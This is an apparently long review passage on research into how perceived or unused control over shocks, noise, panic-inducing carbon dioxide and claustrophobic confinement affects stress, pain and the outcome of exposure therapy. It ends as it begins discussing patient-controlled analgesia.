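In 1970 the psychologists James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel tested how much relief people would get from merely being told they had control. They gave volunteers a series of painful six-second electric shocks and asked them to press a switch as soon as each one began. They then told half the volunteers that pressing quickly enough would shorten the next shocks, and the other half only that the next shocks would be shorter. Everyone received three-second shocks, however fast they pressed.

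The volunteers who thought their speed was shortening the shocks had smaller skin responses than the others, which suggests that they were less aroused. But Vantress notes in a review of the early studies that their heart rates were no different and that they rated the shocks as equally painful.

Geer's volunteers pressed a sham switch at every shock and felt these shocks end sooner than the earlier ones had, which seemed to show that pressing worked. A false belief in control can therefore lower arousal, at least while events seem to confirm it. People in the noise experiments got no such confirmation, because they had a button but left it alone.

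Much of the benefit in experiments like Geer's appears while people wait for the unpleasant event. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* (Buetti and Lleras, 2012) reviews studies that used shocks, loud tones and disturbing pictures. Before the event, people who felt in control were less aroused and reported less discomfort and anxiety than people who did not. Carr found the same timing with noise, including among people who never used their control.

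Glass, Singer and colleagues (1973) returned to the question with a larger team in *Perceived control of aversive stimulation and the reduction of stress responses* and found that skin responses did not decline, with or without control. Two members of the team, David Krantz and Sheldon Cohen, went on to write the blood bank study and the 1980 review of aftereffects. Much of the 1970s evidence on perceived control therefore comes from one circle of researchers, and agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

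The other early experiments in Vantress's review had conflicting results. In Corah and Boffa's study, people reacted less to bursts of white noise they could escape and found them less uncomfortable. Bandler, Madaras and Bem found no difference in skin responses, and their volunteers reported more discomfort from shocks they could escape. Elliott found faster heart rates and more tension when people could control a shock. Vantress suspected that two neglected factors explained the contradictions: whether people could predict when the event would start, and how much control people generally believe they have over their lives.

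### Control and the intensity of pain

Showing that control calms people is easier than showing that it weakens pain. Müller (2011), in *Will it hurt less if I believe I can control it?*, randomly assigned 64 healthy men to receive controllable or uncontrollable painful shocks. On average, the men without control felt more helpless by 1.43 standard deviations, and rated the shocks as more unpleasant by 1.03 and more painful by 0.58. Control therefore affected the unpleasantness ratings almost twice as much as the pain ratings.

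Müller then tested whether helplessness explained the difference in pain. Lack of control correlated at 0.59 with the rise in helplessness and at 0.28 with pain. Once Müller allowed for how helpless each man felt, lack of control no longer predicted pain, but helplessness did, with a coefficient of 0.49. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.49 gives 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 correlation, so helplessness could account for the entire link between control and pain.

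That result fits the view that belief matters more than the control itself. But Müller randomized whether the men had control, not how helpless they felt. Men who found the shocks more painful may have felt more helpless because of the pain, which would produce much the same numbers.

In other experiments, control did not change how bad a stressor seemed. In Meine and colleagues' revised yoked experiment, people with control felt more in control than their yoked partners, but the two groups rated the shock and noise as equally unpleasant (p = 0.93). The groups in Geer's experiment also rated their shocks as equally painful.

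Current theories of pain give a reason to expect some effect from an unused control. Habermann (2025), in *Neural Bases of Subjective Control in Pain Processing*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg, describes a model in which the brain combines the pain a person expects with the signal from the nerves, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. As an invented example, suppose a person expects pain of 40 and the nerves signal 80. If both are equally precise, the person feels 60. If the expectation is only a quarter as precise as the signal, the person feels 72. A stop button could therefore reduce pain without anyone pressing it, but only if having it makes people confidently expect milder pain. Most people told about a stop button have no reason to expect that, because being able to end the pain doesn't mean it will be mild.

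Control also affects how much pain people will accept. Staub, Tursky and Schwartz found in 1971 that people who could give themselves shocks and set the strength took stronger shocks before calling them uncomfortable. In an earlier experiment by Bowers, people who could avoid shocks chose stronger ones and still rated themselves as less anxious. An experimenter who measures only comfort may miss this benefit, because people with control can accept stronger shocks instead of feeling more comfortable.

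### Explanations that need someone to press the button

Most theories explain the benefit of control by what happens when a person uses it. A button that is never pressed is a good test of these theories, because they predict that it won't relieve stress.

#### Predictability

Someone who can stop a noise also knows when it will stop, and many people prefer unpleasant events they can predict. In a 1963 experiment by Pervin, people reported less anxiety if they knew when a shock would come. But Deane, and later Elliott, found that people's hearts sped up more when they knew a shock was coming.

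Geer and Maisel (1972), in *Evaluating the effects of the prediction-control confound*, tried to separate control from predictability. They showed people photographs of victims of violent death. One group could end each photograph by pressing a button, while another could not but knew how long each would last. Both groups heard a warning tone ten seconds before each photograph. The group with the button had smaller skin responses to both the photographs and the tone than the other group. Control therefore reduced these responses more than knowing the timing did, at least when people used it.

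An unpressed button doesn't make the noise more predictable, so if predictability were the whole explanation, people with a button in the noise experiments should have done no better than people without one.

Researchers still find it hard to measure control separately from predictability. Habermann describes a measure that Ligneul proposed in 2021, called transfer entropy. Entropy, written H, is a measure of how uncertain something is. For an outcome O, an action A and the current situation S, the amount of control is:

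H(O | S) − H(O | A, S)

The formula measures how much less uncertain the outcome becomes once we know what the person did. If shocks arrive on a fixed schedule whatever the person does, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the formula gives zero. If a person sometimes presses a working stop button, knowing whether they pressed it helps predict whether the noise will continue, so the result is above zero.

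But if the person never presses the button, their action is always the same, so knowing it adds nothing, and the formula gives zero even though the button works. The person can't have learned that the button works by pressing it, but their belief needn't rest only on what an experimenter says. Habermann notes that people carry beliefs about control from one situation to the next, so years of working light switches and doorbells may be part of why people trust a button they have never tried.

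#### Safety signals and feedback

According to safety signal theory, associated with Martin Seligman, people feel relief when they know that nothing bad is about to happen. If a tone always comes before a shock, silence signals safety, and a person can relax until the next tone. Pressing a button that ends a shock could work the same way, because the press signals that a safe period has begun.

Jay Weiss developed relevant feedback theory from his research on ulcers in rats. He proposed that stress rises with the number of attempts an animal makes to cope, and falls when the animal gets clear feedback that an attempt has succeeded. An animal that makes many attempts and cannot tell whether they are succeeding should therefore be the most stressed.

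People who have a button but never press it get neither a safe period nor any feedback. They also make no attempts to cope, so under Weiss's theory they should be as stressed as people who have no button. Both theories may be right about animals that are working to avoid shock, but they can't explain the results with the unused noise button.

### Explanations that work without a press

#### Learned helplessness

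According to Maier and Seligman, a subject who learns that it cannot affect an outcome will expect the same in later situations and try less. Hiroto (1974) tested this in people, using a loud tone instead of the shock used in most earlier studies. People who had heard a tone they could not stop were later slower to learn to escape one, as were people who generally believed that events were outside their control.

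Someone with an unused button has never learned that their actions don't matter, so this theory predicts that the button will help. It also predicts that the benefit will appear mainly afterwards, on tasks that require effort, which is where Glass and Singer found it. The theory explains less well why Carr's participants were calmer while they waited for the noise to begin, before they had much chance to learn anything.

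It is also unclear whether the people without a button learned to be helpless. Maier and Seligman's dogs struggled and failed, whereas Glass and Singer's participants mostly sat and did paperwork, and may never have looked for a way to stop the noise. But Koffman's passive listeners also did badly on the anagrams, so perhaps people can learn helplessness without trying and failing first.

#### Judging discomfort from one's own behaviour

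Daryl Bem, one of the psychologists who found that escapable shocks felt worse, explained such results differently. He thought people work out how they feel partly by watching what they do, so a person who presses a button to escape a shock concludes that it must have hurt.

By the same reasoning, an unused button would help because the person chose not to press it. Someone who could have stopped the noise and didn't may conclude that it wasn't so bad, while someone without a button had no choice and can't draw that conclusion. Among the theories here, only this one predicts that pressing the button should remove some of the benefit, even if it also ends the noise. Experimenters could test this by comparing how people who later press the button and people who don't rate the same early bursts of noise, though those who press are probably more sensitive to noise to begin with.

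#### The minimax hypothesis

In *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979), the psychologist Suzanne Miller reviewed the experiments on people and concluded that they are less aroused when they wait for an event they can control than when they wait for one they can't, even if they can predict both equally well. She added that "potential (but unexercised) control" seems to have the same effect. The evidence that controllable events also hurt less was weaker, and Miller noted gaps and methodological problems throughout.

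Miller judged the data "grossly inconsistent" with relevant feedback theory and rather inconsistent with safety signal theory and with theories in which people want control for the information it gives them. Miller instead proposed the minimax hypothesis. It holds that people who control an unpleasant event think their relief comes from a stable source, their own response, so they can be sure that future danger will stay below some maximum. People without control think relief comes from something less stable, so they have no such guarantee.

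Under this hypothesis, a person doesn't need to press anything, only to believe that they could if things became bad enough. But the hypothesis is about what people fear, so by itself it doesn't explain why a controllable shock should hurt less. Miller therefore added the assumption that unpleasant events hurt less when people are relaxed beforehand, and thought that the hypothesis then fitted all the data.

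### A worked example

The example that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a person can rate any noise for unpleasantness from 0 to 100. Let M be the worst level the noise could reach, t the level at which the person would press a stop button, and c the cost of pressing it, such as embarrassment or lost payment, on the same scale. Someone without a button has to expect a worst case of M. Someone with a button has to expect:

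W = min(M, t + c)

W is the smaller of M and t + c, where M is the worst the noise can do, t is the level at which the person would give up, and c is the burden of pressing to give up. If M is 90 and t is 60, W is 60 + c when c is below 30, and 90 otherwise.

| Cost of pressing (c) | Worst to be expected (W) | Relief compared with no button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 65 | 25 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 |
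| 40 | 90 | 0 |

When pressing adds 40 to the unpleasantness, pressing at 60 would be as bad as a noise of 100, so the person would rather sit through the worst noise. The button gives no relief whenever pressing adds at least M − t, which is 30 here.

Now suppose that the noise never gets above 50, so the person never presses and hears exactly what somebody without a button hears. With a cost of 5, they still spend the session expecting 65 at worst instead of 90. If stress depends partly on the worst that people think might happen, they should be less stressed than somebody without a button.

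Experimenters could test some of the formula's predictions. When Glass and Singer asked people not to press unless they had to, they raised the cost of pressing, so their button should have helped less than one that people felt free to use. A button should also help tolerant people less. Someone who would press only at 85 gets no relief when the cost is 5, because the two add up to 90. The people who gain most are therefore the most likely to press, so a researcher who excludes everyone who pressed is left with the people the button helped least.

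Trust also matters a great deal, and a working button should give no relief to someone who doesn't trust it at all. If the person thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the button is dead, the worst case is again the full noise, plus the 5 for pressing. A strict minimax rule therefore gives no relief from a button that might fail, however small the chance. People are probably less strict. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are gives 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71, which is worse than the 65 for a button that is sure to work but still well below the 90 for the full noise.

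Some of the earlier results fit this account. Mayhew's button may have done nothing for people who heard predictable noise because they soon learned from the regular bursts how bad the noise would be. Control may have reduced skin responses only to the first few bursts because that was when people knew least about what was coming.

The aftereffects are harder to explain with the minimax hypothesis. Once the tape stopped, nobody had to fear the noise, yet people without a button still gave up sooner on the puzzles. To explain this, we would also have to assume that dread uses up energy or worsens people's mood. Learned helplessness predicts the poor puzzle scores more directly. Carr's result and Glass and Singer's may therefore have different causes. A limit on the worst case may calm people beforehand, and the absence of helplessness may keep up their effort later.

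### When control makes things worse

In a 1981 review, Suzanne Thompson defined perceived control as the belief that one has a response "at one's disposal" that can influence how unpleasant an event is. The definition does not require the person to use that response. Thompson concluded that whether control reduces pain depends on what it means to the person. It should help people who take it to mean that they won't have to go through more than they can bear, an idea close to Miller's, but it may not help those who think it makes them responsible if things go badly.

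Jerry Burger (1989) collected cases in which people reacted badly to having more control. Burger argued that this happens when control makes people worry about how they will look to others, makes a good result less likely (for example, because someone else would choose better), or forces them to know about or pay attention to something they would rather not think about. A stop button could have this last effect, since Glass and Singer's participants may not have considered that the noise might become unbearable until they heard about the button.

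The clearest counterexample is *Subject versus experimenter control in the reaction to pain*, by Weisenberg and colleagues, in which people who had a choice but no power to act on it reacted most to pain. The experiment's five groups differed in the kind of control and in whether the participants or the experimenter had it. The researchers did not expect one of their results: when the experimenter had control, people with high confidence that they could control their pain reacted less to it, and people with low confidence reacted more.

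Weisenberg and colleagues concluded that control people see as inadequate may be worse than none, and that giving responsibility to someone who is already anxious may increase their reaction. In the terms of the worked example, a choice without power leaves M unchanged. It gives people something to decide, and perhaps to blame themselves for, without limiting how bad things can get. A working stop button lets them set that limit, which may be why it helps even people who only ever choose not to press it.

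The evidence from Brady's executive monkeys is weaker. Seligman, Maier and Solomon pointed out in 1971 that Brady had chosen as executives the monkeys that were first to learn to avoid the shock, instead of assigning them at random. Other researchers had found that rats prone to ulcers learn avoidance faster. The executives may therefore have been the monkeys most likely to get ulcers anyway.

Still, using control may have physical drawbacks even when it makes people feel better. In *Differential effects of controllable and uncontrollable acute stress*, researchers exposed 24 men to mild shocks and loud noise for 30 minutes. Uncontrollable stress worsened the men's mood but did not affect their immune measures. Controllable stress did not affect mood, but the men's white blood cells afterwards multiplied less in response to concanavalin A, a plant protein that laboratories use to stimulate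 them. One possible reason is that controlling a stressor takes effort. If so, having control without using it might protect mood without weakening this immune response. However, the sample was small and the researchers did not test that idea.

### Brain imaging of controllable stress and pain

Animal experiments suggested where in the brain to look for effects of control. Habermann explains that when rats can control a shock, neurons in part of the frontal cortex reduce the stress response. The corresponding area in people is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower middle of the forehead. Studies with and without a stressor have found more activity there in people who believe they have control.

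The results are less consistent in the anterior insula, a region that responds to pain and to surprising or important events. Two studies of shock found less activity there when people had control. Studies in which people learned what their actions did, with no threat involved, found more activity when people had more influence. Habermann suggests that the insula may respond to how much an event stands out, since both uncontrollable pain and discovering that one's actions make a difference stand out.

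Habermann also warns that many imaging studies of controllable pain can't separate the effects of control from those of predictability, so Habermann included a comparison condition in an experiment with painful heat.

Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, scanned 22 people who heard an unpleasant high-pitched tone. Before each tone, people could press one button to try to avoid it or another to give up. If they tried and failed, the tone lasted four seconds. If they gave up, it always lasted two. At first no attempt worked, and people gave up more and more often. When new cues were introduced, about half their attempts succeeded, and people went back to trying. Those whose behaviour recovered most also had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

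These choices also suggest that people want control for more than the guarantee against the worst case that the minimax hypothesis describes. When half the attempts succeeded, trying led to about two seconds of tone on average, the same as giving up. People who cared only about limiting the worst case should have kept giving up, because that never brought more than two seconds. But the experimenters had told participants that there was a right moment to press, and participants may have been looking for it so they could avoid every later tone. The experiment doesn't refute Miller, whose claim was about fear and not about which button people choose.

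### Felt control in recent studies

*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier and colleagues, 2025) shows that people's sense of control can differ from the control they have. Of the 130 people who received shocks and noise, 50 could end them by pressing the right key and 80 could not. The researchers asked them five times how much control they felt they had, and grouped them by how their answers changed. Fifty people felt little control throughout. The other 80 felt moderate or increasing control, though at least 30 of them had no way to end the shocks and noise.

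Nearly half of the people without control (38 of 80) felt they had some. People who felt some control reported less helplessness than those who felt little. Those with a steady moderate sense of control, most of whom had none, also became less depressed over the session than those who felt little. Actual control made no difference to depressed mood, and neither actual nor perceived control affected anxiety.

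Meier and colleagues did not assign people to feel in control, so other differences could explain the results. People who felt little control received about a quarter of a second more shock and noise per trial than the steady group. Low mood may also lead people to give low ratings for control.

The experimenters also tried to raise confidence directly. They told 40 of the people without control that a questionnaire had placed them among the 10% who cope best with difficult events, and asked them to describe three situations they had handled well. Their ratings of how well they would cope hardly changed, and they fared no better than the others. Telling people that they cope well is different from telling them that a button works, but the result suggests that people don't always believe or benefit from what an experimenter tells them about themselves.

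Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, varied how much control people felt in a game. Players had to time their actions to stop a spinning wheel, and the researchers made this easier or harder by changing the wheel's speed and the size of the target. Across two studies with 768 adults, people who felt more in control of the wheel felt less stressed. This held after accounting for how difficult people found the game and how often they won, so the link was not just a result of doing well.

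In the second study, 201 people played a version that made them feel highly in control, while 94 watched calming videos. Both groups then faced either a mild task or the lead-up to a standard stress test in which people expect to perform in front of others. Stress rose about 8 points less on the rating scale among the players than among the video watchers (p = 0.012), and it fell about 6 points more after the experimenters explained the study.

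The players had no control over the later stressor, so their earlier sense of control seems to have carried over to the new situation. But unlike the people who watched videos, they had also been active, earned small amounts of money and repeatedly succeeded at something. Fielder and colleagues chose videos to compare control with something else that relaxes people. This makes the result more useful for prevention but leaves open whether control or success produced it. People who have a stop button but never press it have no such successes to draw on.

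## Panic and claustrophobia: a fake dial and unused safety aids

People with panic disorder have sudden attacks of intense fear, with a pounding heart and shortness of breath, and they dread the next one. Researchers can set off an attack in many of these patients by having them breathe air with extra carbon dioxide. The gas makes almost anyone breathless but seldom makes healthy people panic. It is a useful stressor for studying control because it produces the sensations patients fear without putting them in danger.

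### A dial that did nothing

Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989), in *The Influence of an Illusion of Control on Panic Attacks*, had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes (ordinary air contains about 0.04%). The researchers told all the patients that they could turn the gas down with a dial attached to the chair whenever a light in front of them was on, but encouraged them to do so only if they had to. The light stayed on the whole time for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial had no effect, so everyone breathed the full mixture.

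Eight of the ten patients who never saw the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who thought they could turn the gas down. The patients who saw the light also reported fewer and milder symptoms, less anxiety, and fewer catastrophic thoughts, and they found the experience less like their usual attacks.

This is better evidence for the effect of belief than for the value of unused control, because the patients with the light were free to turn the dial. If any of them turned it and happened to feel a little better, the dial would have seemed to work, as the switch did for Geer's volunteers.

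The experiment also had no group without a dial. Ten patients spent 15 minutes waiting for a light that would have let them use the dial, but it never came on. That may be worse than having no dial, as Weisenberg's results on choice without power suggest. Some of the gap between eight attacks and two may therefore come from disappointment in that group rather than relief in the other.

### Later experiments with carbon dioxide

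Zvolensky, Lejuez and Eifert (1998), in *The Role of Offset Control in Anxious Responding*, used a much stronger mixture, 20% carbon dioxide, on people without panic disorder. They gave eight doses to 30 people with a strong fear of suffocation. Those who could not stop the gas reported more anxiety than those who could.

In *The effects of offset control over 20% carbon-dioxide-enriched air on anxious responding*, Zvolensky and colleagues (1999) tested 30 people who were high in anxiety sensitivity, meaning that they feared the bodily signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart. Some could stop the gas only in the first phase of the experiment, and the others only in the second. People reported more anxiety when they had no control, but their heart rates did not differ.

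*Offset Control During Recurrent 20% Carbon Dioxide-Enriched Air Induction* (2001) compared 96 people with high or low anxiety sensitivity in a yoked design. Control over the gas reduced distress only in those with high sensitivity, and the researchers again found no difference in bodily arousal.

The people in these three experiments had a working control and could use it whenever the gas became too much, so the results are weak evidence about control that nobody uses. They do suggest that control matters most to people who see the sensations as a threat. Similarly, Gorlin, Beadel and colleagues (2014), in *The Self-fulfilling Panic Prophecy*, found that people who thought their anxiety was outside their control reacted more strongly to 7.5% carbon dioxide, even after allowing for anxiety sensitivity. But the researchers measured those beliefs rather than assigning them, so something else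 about these people may explain their reactions.

#### A working dial that made no difference

The most direct challenge to the 1989 result came from Welkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*. In their study, 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 healthy people spent an hour and 40 minutes with their heads under a clear plastic canopy. They breathed ordinary air, alternating with 20 minutes of 5% carbon dioxide and later 20 minutes of 7%.

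Beforehand, each person watched one of three videotapes. One gave basic information, another reassured them at length that the procedure was safe, and the third explained how to use a dial to reduce the gas. This dial worked, and its three turns took the mixture from 7% to 5%, then to 3%, then to ordinary air.

The patients who had learned about the dial panicked about as often as the others. Reassurance made people feel less breathless at 5% carbon dioxide, though not at 7%, and it did not prevent panic. The researchers concluded that panic from carbon dioxide is a strong biological effect that occurs whatever people believe about their control over it.

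In some ways this experiment was better than the 1989 study. The people who judged whether a patient had panicked did not know which videotape the patient had seen, and the tapes ensured that everyone in a group heard the same words in the same tone. In the 1989 study, an experimenter who expected the light to help could have revealed that expectation to patients.

But only about a dozen patients saw each tape, and the researchers calculated that they had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. Even so, a gap as wide as the first study's, eight in ten against two in ten, would probably have shown up, which suggests that the first study exaggerated the benefit. The researchers checked how reassured patients felt, but not how much control they felt they had. If patients did not trust the dial, or were alarmed by the idea of using it during an attack, the experiment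 tested something weaker than the belief that they could turn the gas down.

Psychologists still cite the earlier result on its own. For example, the introduction to *Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* (2025), a paper on the fear of losing control, cites the fake dial as evidence that an illusion of control eases panic but does not mention that the working dial failed to ease it.

#### Other people as an unused aid

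Someone who could help but is never asked to may have an effect similar to that of the fake dial. In 1991 Rapee, Telfer and Barlow had people breathe 5.5% carbon dioxide, either with a "doctor" in a white coat present or after hearing that the doctor had left for an emergency. Those without the doctor reported more fear and were more likely to panic. Carter and colleagues found in 1995 that patients with panic disorder were more distressed and more physically aroused without a person they felt safe with. But a companion also offers comfort and distraction, so the effect may not come from control.

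### An antidote that nobody took

The closest match in panic research to Glass and Singer's button is a caffeine experiment. Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, screened 7,064 students and chose 72 who had no history of panic disorder and whose anxiety sensitivity was well above or well below average. They gave each student a strong dose of caffeine in an orange drink.

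The experimenters also left half the students a supposed antidote and a glass of water. They said the medicine would counteract the caffeine if the students became too uncomfortable, but asked them to try their hardest not to take it. Nobody took it, and when asked afterwards, none of them reported having doubted that it was genuine.

The researchers measured how the students felt before the drink and 75 minutes after it. Among the highly sensitive students, average scores for panic symptoms rose from 5.6 to 9.1 without the antidote available and fell from 4.2 to 3.6 with it available. Their negative mood was also lower when they had the antidote, at 13.9 compared with 17.6 on a scale from 10 to 50. Having the antidote made no difference to students with low sensitivity, who were barely troubled by the caffeine. This resembles Mayhew's finding that having a stop button did not help people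 who were coping with predictable noise.

The effect was modest. The test of whether the antidote helped sensitive students more than the others fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.08 for symptoms and 0.12 for mood). Only three students had a panic attack, and two of them had the antidote beside them. Caffeine is also familiar, and the dose may have been too small to frighten many people. Telch and colleagues describe the dose both as 450 milligrams of caffeine and as 450 milligrams of caffeine citrate, which is only about half caffeine by weight.

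Another problem is that the experimenters told only the students without the antidote that the effects would probably last several hours, whatever they did. This warning may have caused some of their distress.

The same instructions bear on Gardner's idea that a consent form works like a stop button. The students without the antidote knew they were free to withdraw, but leaving the room would not have taken the caffeine out of their blood. In a noise experiment, leaving also ends the stressor. This difference could be why an extra means of relief still helped the sensitive students after they had gone through a consent procedure.

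An earlier null result fits this reading. Van den Bergh and colleagues (1993) told half of a group of healthy people that they could stop inhaling 5.5% carbon dioxide at any time, and it made no difference to their anxiety. Telch and colleagues suggest that most of the other half already assumed they could stop.

### Treating claustrophobia with a way out

All these experiments measured how people felt during a stressor or shortly after it, but therapists want to know whether people will still be afraid a month later. The standard treatment for phobias is exposure, in which a person stays in the feared place until the fear falls, and repeats this until the place no longer frightens them.

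Many patients carry safety aids, such as a phone, a bottle of water or a tranquilliser. Some have carried a tranquilliser for years without taking it. Psychologists call such precautions safety behaviours, and many suspect that these behaviours keep phobias going.

Sloan and Telch (2002), in *The Effects of Safety-Seeking Behavior and Guided Threat Reappraisal on Fear Reduction*, found that exposure worked less well for claustrophobic people who had safety aids in the chamber. But in that experiment and a similar one, only about 60% of the people with aids used them, so it was unclear whether using the aids or just having them made exposure less effective.

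Powers, Smits and Telch (2004), in *Disentangling the Effects of Safety-Behavior Utilization and Safety-Behavior Availability During Exposure-Based Treatment*, designed a trial to separate the effects of using safety aids from those of having them available. They screened about 5,000 students at the University of Texas and recruited 72 with a marked fear of enclosed spaces. Three-quarters met every diagnostic criterion for claustrophobia. The rest met all but one, because their fear did not seriously distress them or disrupt their lives.

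The feared place was a black wooden box, 183 centimetres long, 61 wide and 51 high, with a padlock in plain view. Participants lay in it in the dark for six periods of five minutes, with breaks of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five groups:

- exposure with no safety aids
- exposure with aids available, which they were to use only if they felt they must
- exposure with instructions to use at least one aid
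- a placebo, consisting of goggles that flashed and headphones that ticked, supposedly to induce relaxing brain waves
- a waiting list

The aids were a small window with a fan behind it, a door that could be unlocked after two minutes, and a two-way radio to the experimenter. The trial compared the second group, who had the aids but never used them, with people who had no aids and with the third group, who all used them.

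The researchers measured fear by asking participants to lie in the box for as long as they could, up to two minutes, and rate their peak fear from 0 to 100. They counted participants as recovered if their fear had fallen by more than measurement error could explain and was now well outside the range for claustrophobic people.

| Group | People | Peak fear before | Peak fear after | Recovered after treatment | Recovered two weeks later |
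|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, no aids | 17 | 75 | 7 | 94% | 94% |
| Exposure, aids available but unused | 11 | 75 | 30 | 45% | 50% |
| Exposure, aids used | 16 | 73 | 29 | 44% | 45% |
| Placebo | 12 | 72 | 35 | 25% | 30% |
| Waiting list | 15 | 75 | 55 | 0% | not measured |

(The group sizes add up to 71, although the paper gives the total as 72.)

Having the aids at hand halved the recovery rate, and using them made no further difference. The groups had rated their treatments as equally credible beforehand, so lower expectations don't explain the difference in recovery. Powers and colleagues combined the two groups with aids when comparing them with the group without, but the result holds without combining them. Five of the 11 people who only had aids available recovered, compared with 16 of the 17 without aids, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred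 trials.

The claim that having aids is as bad as using them is less certain, because the trial had only 11 people in one group and 16 in the other and could easily have missed a real difference. Nor does the rise in the smaller group's recovery rate between the two tests, from 45% to 50%, show improvement, since three of its 11 members did not return and the number who had recovered fell from five to four.

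#### What the test at the end measured

Everyone took the final test without aids, so the first group had practised under test conditions, while the other two exposure groups lost something they had been relying on. Part of their fear may have been a reaction to that loss. If Powers and colleagues had left the window and the radio in place for the test, the second group might have done much better.

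The result would still matter, since a phobic person will sometimes be stuck in a lift without a phone signal. But it may mean either that people with an unused exit learned less about the box, or that they learned the box is bearable when there is a way out.

### Why an aid might do harm without being used

Paul Salkovskis's 1991 explanation is that people credit the aid with keeping them safe. Someone who believes they would suffocate in the box lies there for half an hour and does not suffocate. If the box has no window, they have to conclude that it has enough air, but if it has one, they can credit the window for their safety and keep their original belief.

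This makes sense for an open window but is less obvious for a shut one, since a person behind a shut window breathes the same air as a person with no window and survives just as well. An unused aid better protects a different belief, that one would lose one's mind if there were no way out, because that belief is never tested while there is a way out.

If that explanation were complete, unused aids should mainly preserve the fear of being trapped. Powers and colleagues used a questionnaire that measured this fear separately from the fear of suffocating, and unused aids seem to have limited improvement in both. People who had aids but didn't use them improved by about 7 points less on each scale than people who had none. People may not reason about their fears as carefully as the explanation assumes.

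*Behavior as information* (2012) reviews other explanations. Keeping track of an aid distracts people from the feared situation, so they take in less of the evidence that the situation is harmless. An aid may also make the situation seem dangerous, because an emergency radio in a box suggests that emergencies happen there. Both explanations apply even to aids that nobody uses.

If Bem's theory were right, by contrast, people who left the window shut should have concluded that the box wasn't so bad and recovered faster. But in the trial, people who left the aids alone did no better than people who used them.

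### The argument for careful use

Exposure is frightening, and it only helps people who go through with it. Some theorists have therefore argued for the "judicious use" of safety aids. *Does the judicious use of safety behaviors improve the efficacy and acceptability* (Deacon, Sy and colleagues, 2010) describes this as the idea that aids may make the treatment easier to tolerate without making it less effective. On this view, a patient who gets into the box with a radio is better off than one who refuses to get in.

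Part of the evidence Powers and colleagues cite against safety aids is compatible with this. In 1984 Williams, Dooseman and Kleifield treated people who feared heights or driving with guided mastery, which included gradually dropping their safety behaviours, and it worked better than exposure alone. Telch, Sloan and Smits reported in 2000 that patients with panic disorder did better in the long run if they phased out their safety behaviours after eight weeks of therapy. Both findings suggest that patients should give up their aids eventually, but not that they must do without them from the first session.

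The defenders' main evidence is a failed replication. In *Failure to replicate the deleterious effects of safety behaviors in exposure therapy*, Sy and colleagues (2011) assigned 58 claustrophobic students to the same three kinds of exposure: no aids, aids available and aids used. All three groups improved, and the safety aids did not reduce the benefit as they had in Texas. The original trial had only 44 people in its exposure groups, so there is no good reason to trust its result more. Its 94% recovery rate among people without aids, after half an hour of treatment, may have been unusually high by chance.

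Eight years later, another group of researchers reanalyzed data from the 39 students in that trial who had aids. They examined how much the students had come to expect less danger and feel more able to cope, changes they call inhibitory learning. *The effects of safety behavior availability versus utilization on inhibitory learning* (2019) reports that having the aids available interfered with this learning more than using them did.

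If that holds up, an unused exit may be worse for recovery than a used one. Someone told to open the window can do so and then get on with lying in the box, while someone allowed to open it if they must has to keep monitoring their own fear for half an hour to decide whether they need to. But this was a second analysis of a small sample, and the groups differed in what they expected, while their fear had fallen by similar amounts.

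A 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues did not settle the dispute. It found no compelling evidence either for removing safety aids from exposure or for adding them. Having a way out may therefore cause the harm that Powers and colleagues found, but this has not been established.

### Calm now, fear later

Michael Telch worked on both the caffeine experiment and the claustrophobia trial, and the instructions in the two were nearly the same. Participants in both heard that help was available and that they should use it only if they had to, and nobody used it. The students with the antidote were less distressed an hour later, but those with the window were more afraid of the box after treatment.

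These results are compatible because they concern different moments. Under Miller's minimax hypothesis, having an exit calms people because it limits how bad things can get. But the exit also keeps them from learning that the worst would not have happened without it. Powers and colleagues note that phobic patients say they feel less anxious when their aids are within reach, and advise therapists to have patients leave their tablets at home, not just avoid taking them.

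Having an unused safety aid should have a drawback only where the fear is mistaken. Glass and Singer's noise really was unpleasant, so people with a button had no false belief about it to unlearn and could take the relief without a later drawback. People in the box were afraid of something harmless, and the treatment was meant to show them that. When the danger is real, as in a burning building, having an exit does not prevent anyone from learning anything useful.

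The evidence that unused control calms people and the evidence that it slows recovery come from different experiments, with different people and stressors. Powers and colleagues compared fear before and after treatment, not during it, so their trial does not show that the people with aids were calmer in the box. A trial could measure fear during each exposure, then test half of each group with the aids available and half without. If people with unused aids were calm during exposure, and at the end were calm only when the aids were available, they would be relying on the aids to stay calm. If they were still afraid at the end even with the aids available, the aids would have slowed their recovery outright.

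## Patient-controlled painkillers after surgery and in cancer care

Many patients recovering from an operation have patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), a pump that gives a small set dose of painkiller, usually morphine or another opioid, when the patient presses a button. People often cite PCA as an example of the benefits of control, claiming that patients who control their own doses have less pain and use less of the drug.

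Patients on patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) press the button, often several times an hour, so studies of PCA test control that is used. These studies can't directly show whether having a button helps someone who never presses it. But if patients with a button had less pain than patients given the same amount of drug without one, control would seem to have a benefit beyond the drug, and people who never press the button might share it.

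### How the pump works

*Patient-controlled analgesia morphine for the management of acute pain* (Oon, Nik Ab. Rahman and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a demonstration by Roe in 1963. In 1968 Philip Sechzer tested small injections that a nurse gave whenever the patient asked, and by 1971 was using a machine instead of the nurse.

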